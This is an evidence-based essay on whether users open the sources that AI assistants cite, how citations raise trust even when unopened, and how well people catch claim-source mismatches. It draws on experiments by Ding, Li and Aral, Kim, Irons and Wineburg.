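The simplest reason users don't open cited sources is that the answer looks complete. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants could verify an assistant's answers through links or their own searches. One participant who did neither explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". A summary that looks complete can still be wrong, so this reasoning makes sense only if the purpose of a source is to provide more information.

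Checking also takes minutes, while reading an answer takes seconds. Most questions matter little, and most of what assistants say in answer to everyday questions is right. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, for example, only about 4% of the claims contradicted a cited page or had conflicting evidence. People who check such answers will mostly find that they didn't need to.

Some people do click because they have doubts. The Reuters Institute found that chatbot users most often clicked through because they wanted more detail, but they were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source. In the Ipsos survey, about a third of users felt no need to click if they completely trusted the source, and about a third felt no need if they completely distrusted it.

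### The case for rarely checking

Someone who seldom opens a source may be making a sensible choice. If catching one error takes 80 minutes of checking, as in the earlier example, checking is worthwhile only if the average error would waste more of their time than that. Checking the answer to a pub quiz question, for example, would take more time than it saved.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how workers check AI output. In this model, workers should spend less time checking when they believe the error rate is lower. Under some assumptions, improving the AI therefore doesn't reduce the number of errors they miss.

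A small calculation shows why. Let q be the chance that an answer contains an error, L the cost of acting on the error, in minutes of the user's time, and t the number of minutes she spends checking. Suppose that her chance of missing an error falls exponentially as she checks, as e^(−λt), where a higher λ means that she finds errors faster. Her expected cost is the time spent plus the expected damage:

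cost = t + qL·e^(−λt)

She should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute's worth of damage. That happens at

t* = ln(λqL) / λ

provided that λqL is greater than 1. If it is smaller, even a brief check costs more than it saves, and she shouldn't check at all. When she does check for the best length of time, the chance that an error occurs and gets past her is

q·e^(−λt*) = 1 / (λL)

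The error rate q has dropped out. Suppose a homeowner considering a heat pump would lose the equivalent of 100 hours by acting on a wrong answer, and has an even chance of finding an error within two minutes of checking. She should check for about 13 minutes if 5% of answers contain an error, and about 9 minutes if 1% do. In both cases, about one answer in 2,100 will mislead her. A more accurate assistant therefore saves her time without reducing that risk, but a faster way of checking would reduce it. The risk stays exactly the same only with the exponential curve. With the other curves tried in *Counting the Bandages*, users of better models miss slightly more errors.

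### When the argument fails

The calculation assumes that users know the error rate. If the homeowner believes it is 1% when it is 20%, she will still stop after 9 minutes, and about one answer in 100 will mislead her, roughly twenty times as many as if she had known. A user who never opens a source is also unlikely to discover that her estimate is wrong. In the Ipsos survey, about a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves calls this complacency. Daily users may also have learned that the answers are usually good, or trusting people may use AI Mode more.

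Rarely checking is also reasonable only if people make exceptions when a mistake would be serious. *When Should I Trust This?* reports that 38.9% of respondents said high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check, but concludes that people did not verify consistently. *Counting the Bandages* also cites experimental evidence from 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

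The logs are harder to interpret because none of them records what the user stood to lose. Shi and colleagues found that 13.6% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside visit when the household was mostly browsing technical sites for developers, and 12.9% when it was mostly browsing academic sites, compared with an average of 5.4%. The rates could be higher because mistakes matter more in this kind of work, or because programmers and students need the manual or the paper anyway. A convincing test would vary the stakes at random and count how many citations people open.

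Users who check selectively also need to know which answers to check, and many choose the ones that look odd. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". An expert can often sense when an answer is wrong, but the homeowner doesn't know how much a heat pump should save, so a figure of 40% looks no stranger to her than 15%.

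Finally, skipping the check may harm someone other than the user. If the homeowner repeats the 40% figure to her neighbours and one of them buys a heat pump without insulating first, the neighbour loses the money. The homeowner would not have considered that loss when deciding whether to spend two minutes on the source.

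## How citations affect trust when nobody opens them

If seeing citations makes users more willing to believe an answer, even when they never open them, citations can do harm as well as good, because a wrong answer can have as many links as a right one. Two experiments from early 2024 tested the effect on trust by randomly choosing who saw citations. Citations raised trust slightly in both, but the results seem to conflict on whether the quality of the citations mattered.

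### Citations on people's own questions

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. One group saw no citations, another saw one per answer, and a third saw five. Each citation was a bare numeral that showed its web address only when the cursor rested on it. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

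Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got "valid" ones. Software found these by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer and taking the top results. GPT-4 hadn't used these pages, so they did not necessarily support the answer. The other 87 people got addresses drawn at random from other participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about tax returns.

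Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both groups with citations gave significantly higher ratings than the group without, by 4–5% of the scale's range, but five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one.

After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations, and that random citations scored 0.27 points below valid ones. That puts random citations about 0.13 points above no citations. The researchers write in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but they report no direct test of the 0.13-point difference, which is small enough to be due to chance.

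The researchers counted a citation as checked if the participant hovered over it, which revealed the web address but not the page. Participants checked at least one citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. In the group with five citations, 58% of people checked at least once, compared with 25% in the group with one. When participants checked a random citation, they gave the answer an average trust rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

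Participants tended to trust an answer less if they had checked its citations by hovering over them. This doesn't show that checking lowers trust, because participants chose when to check. The researchers' interpretation is that doubt led them to check. But an odd web address may have made them doubt the answer, or a third factor, such as a hard question or a sceptical temperament, may have caused both. The regression uses trust to predict checking, but the same association would appear whichever came first.

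Participants who hovered over a random citation did not rate the chatbot's later answers any lower, which suggests that what they saw did little to reduce their trust. But only an experiment that randomly assigned who saw the web addresses could show how checking affects trust.

### Links on answers about public policy

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They recruited 4,927 US adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and showed them Google's AI-written answers to nine search questions. Five were policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The others covered inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change. One group of 814 saw the answers without links, another of 785 saw the same text with links, and the rest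 saw other variations.

Li and Aral measured trust by averaging participants' ratings of how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a 7-point scale, with the bias rating reversed. Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points, or about 1.5% and 2% of the scale's range. These effects are small. By comparison, highlighting the statements that Google was unsure about lowered trust by 0.16 points.

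Participants could open the links, but most of them probably opened few. Li and Aral counted all clicks on each page, including those used to give the ratings. The group with links made 0.33 more clicks per page than the group without links and spent six seconds longer on each page. Even if every extra click opened a link, participants would have opened only about one link for every three answers.

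Links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one. People with degrees already trusted AI answers more, so links may have had less room to raise their trust. The effect was also larger among Democrats and among people who had not worked in technology. Li and Aral estimated the effect separately in each of these groups, so the differences between groups are less certain than the overall result.

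Li and Aral altered one link in some of the answers to test whether link quality affected trust. Each participant in the group with links saw three altered answers, chosen at random from seven. For five of the seven questions, the altered link was broken, and for the other two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants spent longest on the first answer they saw, but showed no sign of noticing a bad link even there.

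### Does it matter whether the citations are good?

| | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ten of the participant's own | Nine set by the researchers |
| What participants saw | Numerals, with the address on hovering | Clickable links |
| Measure of trust | One rating, 1 to 10 | Average of five ratings, 1 to 7 |
| Gain from citations | 4–5% of the scale | 1.5% of the scale |
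| Bad citations | Every citation random | One bad link in three of seven answers |
| Effect of bad citations | −0.27 points | −0.02 points, not significant |

Several of these differences could explain why quality mattered in one experiment and not in the other. In the first, participants given random citations saw only random citations for ten questions. In the second, a bad link appeared beside good ones, so a participant who opened one link could easily miss it. Li and Aral state in their abstract that links raise trust even when they are "incorrect or hallucinated", but they did not test answers in which every link was bad. People may also recognise an irrelevant web address more easily when they asked the question themselves.

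However, the effect of citation quality in Ding and colleagues' experiment may be a fluke. A citation numeral looks the same whether the address behind it is valid or random, so participants could see the difference only by hovering over it, which they did on about one answer in ten. For those answers alone to produce an average gap of 0.27 points, participants would have had to rate them nearly 3 points lower. But answers whose random citations participants checked averaged 7.55, much less than a point below the usual rating for an answer with citations. The researchers also found no evidence that discovering a bad citation made participants trust later answers less, which could have produced a gap too. The most likely remaining explanation is that the 87 people with random citations happened to be slightly less trusting than the 110 with valid ones.

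The statistics also overstate the certainty of the gap between valid and random citations. Ding and colleagues treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them and some people rate everything highly. Li and Aral's basic analysis had the same problem, and it gave a p-value below 0.001 for the effect of links on trust. When they randomly reshuffled participants among the groups 500 times to see how often chance would produce an effect that large, the p-value rose to 0.030. This implies that the true margin of error was roughly twice as wide as in the basic analysis. If the same is true of Ding and colleagues' data, the gain from valid citations is still barely significant, but the gap between valid and random ones is not.

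A citation's quality probably has little effect on people who never look at the source. The two experiments are fairly consistent with each other if the presence of a citation raises trust a little and its quality matters only to the few who check.

Two later experiments found no clear gain in trust. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Those who saw source icons under the answer did not rate it as significantly more accurate than those who saw no icons. But each of these two groups had only about 500 people, and each person rated only one answer, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as Li and Aral's.

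In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay. They compared four ways of displaying sources with a version that had none. When the source details were always visible, people hovered over them about 25 times on average, but every design averaged less than one click per person. None of the four had a significant overall effect on how credible people found the chatbot, but a sidebar that kept the sources beside the text moved people's views further towards the position they were researching.

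If that result holds up, visible sources can persuade people without changing their opinion of the chatbot. The evidence is weak, though, because the result barely passed the usual test of significance and He and Liu tested dozens of effects. They also accounted separately for the number of citations, so the estimate seems to describe an empty sidebar.

### Why an unopened citation might raise trust

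Ding and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is social proof, the tendency to accept something because other people appear to endorse it. A citation suggests that somebody besides the chatbot supports the claim. If social proof were the explanation, five citations should have increased trust more than one did, but they didn't. The researchers suggest that one source may be enough to convince people. That would reconcile the theory with the result, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

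The second explanation is that a citation makes the assistant look accountable. The philosopher Annette Baier described trust as a willingness not to monitor someone, as when a customer leaves a mechanic to repair a car unsupervised. Ding and colleagues add that being able to monitor someone may itself build trust, even if nobody does it. A mechanic who invites customers to watch seems to have nothing to hide. This explains better than the first why one citation raised trust about as much as five, and why people didn't need to open it for it to have that effect.

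People may also read a link as a sign that work went into an answer. One of the eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". That inference is reasonable for a student essay or a newspaper article, because finding references takes effort and careless writers often skip it. But an assistant can add links to a careless answer with almost no extra work.

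No experiment has cleanly separated the effect of accountability from that of appearing to have done research. An experiment could show the same sources either as working links or as plain text. The working links should raise trust more if accountability matters, while both versions should do about equally well if people are responding to the appearance of research. The source icons in *When Should I Trust This?* were part of a screenshot, so nobody could open them, and they had no clear effect. That fits the accountability explanation, but the experiment had no clickable version for comparison.

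The third explanation is that people recognise the publisher. This can't account for most of the effect in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because participants who didn't hover never saw a web address. It could still add to the effect in ordinary use, since many assistants show the publisher's name or logo beside the claim.

### Respected names

The best recent evidence on how respected names affect trust comes from news messages rather than AI. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages, either with no source or labelled as coming from BBC News. The label made messages significantly more credible, and people's responses to false messages with the label were statistically indistinguishable from their responses to true ones.

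Other experiments that Vaccari and colleagues review had more mixed results. In Colombia and Mexico, people found false stories more credible when they came with a link to the outlet that had published them. In Hong Kong, naming a source made no difference across the whole sample. In an experiment with Facebook headlines, making the publisher more visible generally had no effect either, because people already judged headlines by their plausibility. The publisher mattered when its reputation was at odds with the headline's plausibility, for instance when a reputable outlet had published something misleading.

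An assistant can easily attach a respected name to a claim that the publisher never made. A homeowner might doubt that a heat pump cuts bills by 40% if the figure came from the firm that sells it. If the assistant cited a government energy agency instead, she would have more reason to believe the figure, even if the link led to a real agency page that gave a different number.

People's own accounts suggest that names like these affect their trust. In *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, participants said that links would make them more confident in a chatbot's answers, and they put more trust in sources connected to medical centres and research. In interviews for *Where Information Comes From*, a study by CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, most American participants were sure that certain news sites were credible. Almost no one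 interviewed in the US or India could explain how they judged this, beyond a vague sense that some outlets have a political slant.

People may also be less likely to check a citation when they respect the source. AOP's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) reports that the more people trust the cited source, the more likely they are to accept an AI answer without clicking. Publishers have an interest in this finding because it supports their case that AI companies profit from their reputations, but it is still plausible.

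### When the answer is wrong

Two of the answers in Li and Aral's experiment were wrong, which gives a direct, though accidental, test of whether links make people trust errors. Google's answer to a question about how governments fight inflation recommended raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the title of one source, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", revealed the mistake. The other wrong answer said that adults need a certain booster every ten years between the ages of 19 and 26, while the cited page recommended it for a much wider age range. Links did not significantly raise trust in that answer, but they didn't for most of the other questions either.

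People often can't recognise a wrong answer by reading it, so they have little reason to doubt one that comes with a reassuring citation. In *When Should I Trust This?*, people rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. The incorrect answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times higher than the one in the correct answer.

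The extra trust may mislead users, because comparisons between assistants don't show that citations reliably mark better answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested several models on questions about the news, with instructions to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. A user who judged the two by how often they cited sources would have preferred the less accurate one. A given assistant's cited answers could still be better than its uncited ones, which would be more useful for a user to know.

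If people rarely open citations, even a small rise in trust could outweigh the errors they catch. Suppose the homeowner accepts 80% of the wrong answers she gets when there are no citations. With citations, she catches about 1.3% of the errors, as in the earlier example of users who open a given link 2% of the time. If the citations also make her more trusting, so that without checking she would accept a fraction a of the wrong answers, she ends up accepting

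a × (1 − 0.013)

of them. This equals the original 80% when a is about 81.1%. A rise of only one percentage point in her willingness to believe wrong answers would therefore cancel all the benefit of her checks. Nobody has measured the size of this rise in everyday use. The experiments measured ratings of trust, and a gain of 1.5–5% on a rating scale doesn't translate directly into a share of answers accepted. The balance is better when people open more sources, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where real sources reduced overreliance.

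Citations also make people more willing to accept right answers, which helps anyone who would otherwise be too sceptical. If 95% of answers are right and citations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, a user accepts 19 extra right answers for every extra wrong one. That is a good trade for pub quiz questions, but it could be a very bad one for questions about drug doses, where a single wrong answer can cause serious harm.

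## Whether users who open a source notice that it does not support the claim

People who open a source often fail to correct a wrong answer. In an experiment with hard factual questions, people who opened a source behind a wrong answer still got the question wrong 63% of the time. In an experiment with an easier task, where one short article contained everything they needed, people caught about three-quarters of the errors.

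### Sources behind wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The 12 questions came from children's books of surprising facts. In a pilot, fewer than half of people answered any given question correctly, which is worse than guessing.

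Each participant answered eight of the questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

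The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so participants generally had a fair chance of discovering that Theta was wrong. Kim and colleagues measured whether participants' final answers were correct, so the results don't show separately whether participants found the relevant passage, compared it with the claim or changed their minds.

| What Theta provided | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong |
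|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised participants' accuracy from 21.8% to 31.8%. Real assistants nearly always explain their answers, and with an explanation the rise was smaller, from 17.2% to 23.1%. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although more than two-thirds of the participants with sources answered incorrectly.

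Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Participants opened a source for 25.8% of the answers that cited any, and did so about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because careful or sceptical people click more. Those who didn't click still did better than participants without sources, who were right 19.5% of the time. Nearly half of the extra right answers that came with sources were from people who hadn't opened any. The visible web addresses may have given them hints, or the 4.7-point gap may be due to chance.

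To estimate how much opening a source helped, suppose that the people who clicked would otherwise have been right 19.5% of the time. Opening a source then corrected

(37.0 − 19.5) / (100 − 19.5) ≈ 22%

of the answers they would have got wrong. The earlier estimate that users who open a given link 2% of the time catch 1.3% of errors assumed that they usually succeed at the later steps. If only 22% of people who open a link correct the error, the total falls to about 0.4%. The true figure for everyday questions is probably higher, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. But errors that sound right are also the ones people most need sources to catch.

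Many participants accepted answers with inconsistencies they could have noticed without opening a source. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Many people evidently find it hard to compare two statements, even in the same paragraph, or don't try.

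People did better when a researcher was watching. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT on an hour-long video call. Participants checked sources in 63.8% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them. In the 11 cases where they checked the sources behind a wrong answer, they ended up with the right answer in seven and still agreed with ChatGPT in four. One participant accepted a calculation based on the wrong size for a Go board, then found the mistake by checking the sources. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable rate, and people who have to explain their thinking to a researcher are probably more careful than usual.

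### Checking against a single article

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested people under more favourable conditions. They asked 162 US adults to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three popular science articles on protecting threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% were wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three aids: the full article, which they could scroll and search; the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording; or an AI-written explanation of why the answer was appropriate. The researchers excluded people who didn't appear to use their aid, so the results apply only to people who open a source.

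| Aid | Time per answer | Judgments that were right | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | About 81% | About 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | About 41% | About 2% |

The last two columns are calculations from the published averages. If a is the share of judgments that were right and p is the share of answers that people accepted, then the share of wrong answers they rejected is

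(a − p + 0.3) / 0.6

People with the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers, which gives (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 74%.

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they differed greatly in how many errors they caught. People given AI explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers and missed most of the errors. They may have been unusually trusting because the researchers told them that a different AI would check each answer. The researchers had actually prompted that AI to justify the answers. People given three paragraphs caught the most errors but rejected about one in six correct answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that they may have rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't contain enough information to confirm them.

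Accuracy was similar with all three aids when the answer was a simple fact, such as the location of a study. Lists and summaries were harder to judge, and people with the full article judged them significantly more accurately than people with AI explanations.

Participants probably caught more errors than Kim and colleagues' did because the task was easier. They knew they were looking for errors, and the article always contained the answer. Many of the errors were blatant. One wrong answer moved a study from Scotland to Alberta, Canada, and another replaced motion-activated cameras with drones. None of the errors was a missing "up to", as in the heat pump article, so ordinary users would probably catch fewer than 74% of subtler errors. Even at 74%, users who open a given link 2% of the time would catch only about 1.5% of errors.

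### Earlier evidence on passages and explanations

An older experiment also found that reading the evidence helps people moderately and that a convincing explanation can mislead them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half of the claims were true.

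People with no help judged 59% of the claims correctly. Those given ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs judged 73% correctly and took about 2.5 minutes per claim, while those given an explanation from ChatGPT judged 74% correctly and took about one minute. But ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the claims. On those, people who saw its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people with the paragraphs and 49% for people with no help. Showing people both the explanation and the paragraphs took longer than showing the explanation alone and did not significantly improve their accuracy.

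Newer models make fewer mistakes than the version of ChatGPT that Si and colleagues used, so their explanations should mislead people less often, but the main difficulties with reading evidence remain. For nearly a fifth of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the information needed to judge the claim. People also misread what was there. One person, judging the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times, wrote that they had found only a couple of tours in the articles, then marked the claim as true.

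People were also overconfident when they were wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who took longer were hardly more accurate.

### How long the checks take

Checking 50 citations at 2.5 minutes each takes about two hours. At that rate, an average ChatGPT answer with 9.5 references would take about 24 minutes. Reports from Google's deep research agent averaged 113 links in the test by Rao and colleagues, and checking that many would take nearly five hours. People in Si and colleagues' experiment were right 73% of the time, and a user with the same accuracy would misjudge about 13 of the 50 citations.

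Easy checks are faster. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with the full article needed 46 seconds per check, so 50 checks would take 38 minutes at that rate. But those people judged five answers from each article, while a user checking an assistant's citations often has to navigate a new page for each one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't, so a quick look at the sources may add only about a minute.

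Technical claims can take much longer to check. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) spent over 400 hours of expert time checking 944 claims in reports by deep research agents, or about 25 minutes per claim. This included several rounds of review and searches of the wider scientific literature, which is more than checking a citation requires. A single difficult claim could take hours. The researchers also noticed that people concentrated well on the first several claims in a report but became less accurate later, so a user who checks 50 citations in one sitting may miss more errors near the end.

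### The mismatches that are hardest to see

No experiment seems to have compared how often users catch different types of mismatch between a claim and its source. Mismatches are probably hardest to notice when the claim and the source use nearly the same words.

A claim can be broader than its source. Huang and colleagues found an example in SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that annotators had compared with research abstracts. One claim stated that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, and the annotators had marked it as supported by a Swedish study. But the study's finding of no convincing association applied only to common variants of the gene. The study also looked at a rare mutation, which 0.7% of the women with cancer and 0.4% of the other women carried, though this difference could have been due to chance.

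Huang and colleagues ran their own AI checker on 188 claims from the SciFact dataset and reviewed the 29 where it disagreed with the annotators' label. In 12 of them, the abstract didn't justify the label. If annotators building a dataset make this mistake, a hurried reader probably will too.

The second type of error is a missing qualifier, as in the heat pump example. It is hard to notice because people tend to look for the claim's words on the page, and all of them are there. To catch the error, they have to check whether the claim omits anything important from the passage.

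The third is a number that measures something else. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which someone asked Google's Gemini to analyse how people used a shopping website. Gemini reported that 31.3% of users left between putting an item in their cart and starting to pay. In the data, 67.3% of South African mobile visitors added an item to their cart and 36% reached the checkout. The difference is 31.3% of all these visitors. Of those who had put something in their cart, about 47% (31.3 / 67.3) left before reaching the checkout. A manager who thought only 31.3% of shoppers with items in their cart had left would badly underestimate the problem, even though Gemini calculated the number correctly.

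A common number is especially easy to match with the wrong thing. In one of the AI-written research papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, a result of 0.1000 appeared in 24 places in the agent's files. The closest match was a software setting, and the human reviewers concluded that the number did not belong to the result the paper described.

Huang and colleagues list other errors that keep most of the source's wording, such as reversing cause and effect or merging two separate facts into one misleading claim. A user can catch these errors only by working out how the parts of the sentence relate to each other.

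### Sources that are hard to read

A user who can read only the abstract or first page of a paywalled paper may wrongly conclude that it does not support a claim, when the supporting result is in a table near the end. The evaluation of *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool that checks references in scientific papers, found that the tool sometimes made the same mistake. It retrieved only the publicly visible first pages and labelled the claim "Not Supported" instead of warning that the source was inaccessible.

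Failing to find support for a claim is weak evidence of an error, even when the whole source is available. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built software that confirmed a number only when it could identify the matching result. When people checked the numbers it couldn't confirm, they found a proper source for 57% of them in one sample and 72% in another. A user who skims a long page and finds nothing should therefore be cautious about concluding that the assistant made a mistake.

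A long source makes it harder to find the relevant passage and to know when to stop looking. A user who stops at the first sentence that supports the claim may miss a later paragraph that limits it. To be confident that the source does not support the claim, she may have to read all of it.

A user who can't read a source's language has to rely on a translation, which may lose the qualifiers that matter. If she asks the same assistant to translate the page, she is relying on the system she was trying to check. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often relying on a translation leads users to miss a mismatch between the source and the claim.

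A user may not understand a technical source well enough to check a claim, even with the right passage in front of her. In the shopping example, Gemini let the user see the code behind its answer, but someone who can't program would learn little from it. A reader of the CHEK2 study would need to know what a common variant is to see why the claim was too broad.

### Whether experts do better

Experts know the vocabulary and can better judge whether a result is plausible, but they also miss many errors. Huang and colleagues asked PhD students to check deep research reports in fields where the students had published. Among the claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, 120 of which they had altered to introduce an error. The researchers told the students they would receive full pay only if they passed hidden tests.

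Without AI help, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they were highly confident. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The students' score implies that they caught between 53% and 73% of the altered claims, depending on how many genuine ones they accepted.

That is no better than the 74% that ordinary people achieved with the full article in Irons and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks were very different. The students had to judge claims against the scientific literature in general, and many of the errors were subtle. The comparison suggests only that a hard check can cancel out the advantage of expertise. No experiment seems to have compared experts and ordinary users on the same citations, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

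Expertise may also be narrow. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a specialist in one area of language model research became slower and less accurate when checking a report on a neighbouring one. Most people ask assistants about subjects much further from what they have studied.

Experts also need a lot of time. In *FactReview* (2026), master's and PhD students who had reviewed papers before took 95.6 minutes and found 5.6 problems per paper, on average, without AI help. Reviewers given a report from an AI tool found 9.4, so those working alone must have missed at least 40% of the problems on average.

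Many experts do not check citations thoroughly when they have other work to do. Of 30 peer reviewers surveyed in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected that a submission contained a fake reference. In a larger survey, *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), 87.7% of 203 participants named lack of time as an obstacle to checking whether a paper's citations support its claims. Almost half mentioned mental effort, and 43.3% mentioned unfamiliarity with the field.

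Ordinary users face the same obstacles, but most feel able to judge what an assistant tells them. *When Should I Trust This?* surveyed 1,000 US users and found that 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's responses, and about 45% were quite or extremely confident.

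## How fact-checkers, historians and students judge an unfamiliar source

A source can support a claim word for word and still be poor evidence for it. Suppose the heat pump article came from a "Home Warmth Institute" that heat pump manufacturers had quietly set up and funded. The homeowner could compare the passage with the assistant's sentence and see no mismatch. She would have to look elsewhere to learn who funded the institute, because nothing on the page would show it.

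For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with PhDs and 25 first-year Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. Participants thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens. Before each task, the researchers reminded participants that they could click on anything, open new tabs and search the web. The paper describes three of the six tasks in detail.

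Most historians and students read vertically, meaning they stayed on the site and judged it by what they found there. The fact-checkers read laterally, meaning they left the site almost at once and opened new tabs to see what others said about whoever was behind it.

### Two paediatric organisations

In the first task, participants compared articles about school bullying from two organisations with similar names, spending up to five minutes on each site. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes a leading medical journal. The American College of Pediatricians split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200–500 members. In its article, the College advised schools not to build anti-bullying programmes around particular groups, although gay students suffer more bullying than their classmates.

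All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Many historians thought both sites were reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the College. One fact-checker, whom the paper calls Checker C, reached his verdict on the College in under two minutes:

1. He looked at the article for eight seconds and said that he would first see what he could find on the organisation.
2. He typed its name into Google and opened the Wikipedia entry, which described a socially conservative group that had broken away from the Academy. The entry linked to a newspaper story and to criticism from civil rights organisations.
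3. After a minute and twenty seconds, he went back to the article. He now noticed the phrase "no group should be singled out" and took it as a coded reference to groups such as gay students. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

Historian M never left the page. She noticed that a doctor had signed the article and that it had an abstract and references. She compared the site to WebMD, a popular health website, and concluded that the article was probably "pretty reliable" because an expert had written it and cited other experts. She did not find out what kind of organisation had published it.

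Some of what a search turns up, such as the size of the two organisations, doesn't depend on politics. That matters if a reader who shares the College's views objects that Checker C simply adopted its critics' verdict. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, had also complained that the College took language from his book out of context.

### Who runs minimumwage.com

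The second task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that raising American wages as Denmark had done would increase food prices and reduce the number of jobs. The site's "About" page names its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both, but neither site mentions the firm. If participants had not reached the institute's site after five minutes, the researchers told them that someone else paid for minimumwage.com and gave them three more minutes to find out who.

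Checker A spent six seconds on the article before opening the "About" page. She read the institute's description of itself, called it "profoundly not helpful" and searched for its name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations. The entry identified the institute as a front group and quoted a reporter who had visited it and seen no evidence of an office. She followed the quotation to a radio network's story and searched the page for the institute's initials instead of reading it all. The check took a little over two minutes.

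Historian K left the page, but she lacked the search skills to benefit from doing so. She typed "minimum wage.com" into Google, with a space, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding "conservative?" brought up nothing useful either, so she went back to the site and started to assess its research. Before the prompt, 80% of students had spent no time finding out who was behind the site, and one had spent two minutes playing with an interactive map of state wage rates.

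### Who paid for a lawsuit

The third task began with a printed news report about nine students who had won a lawsuit against California's job protections for teachers. Participants had five minutes to find out who had paid the students' legal bill of more than a million dollars. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

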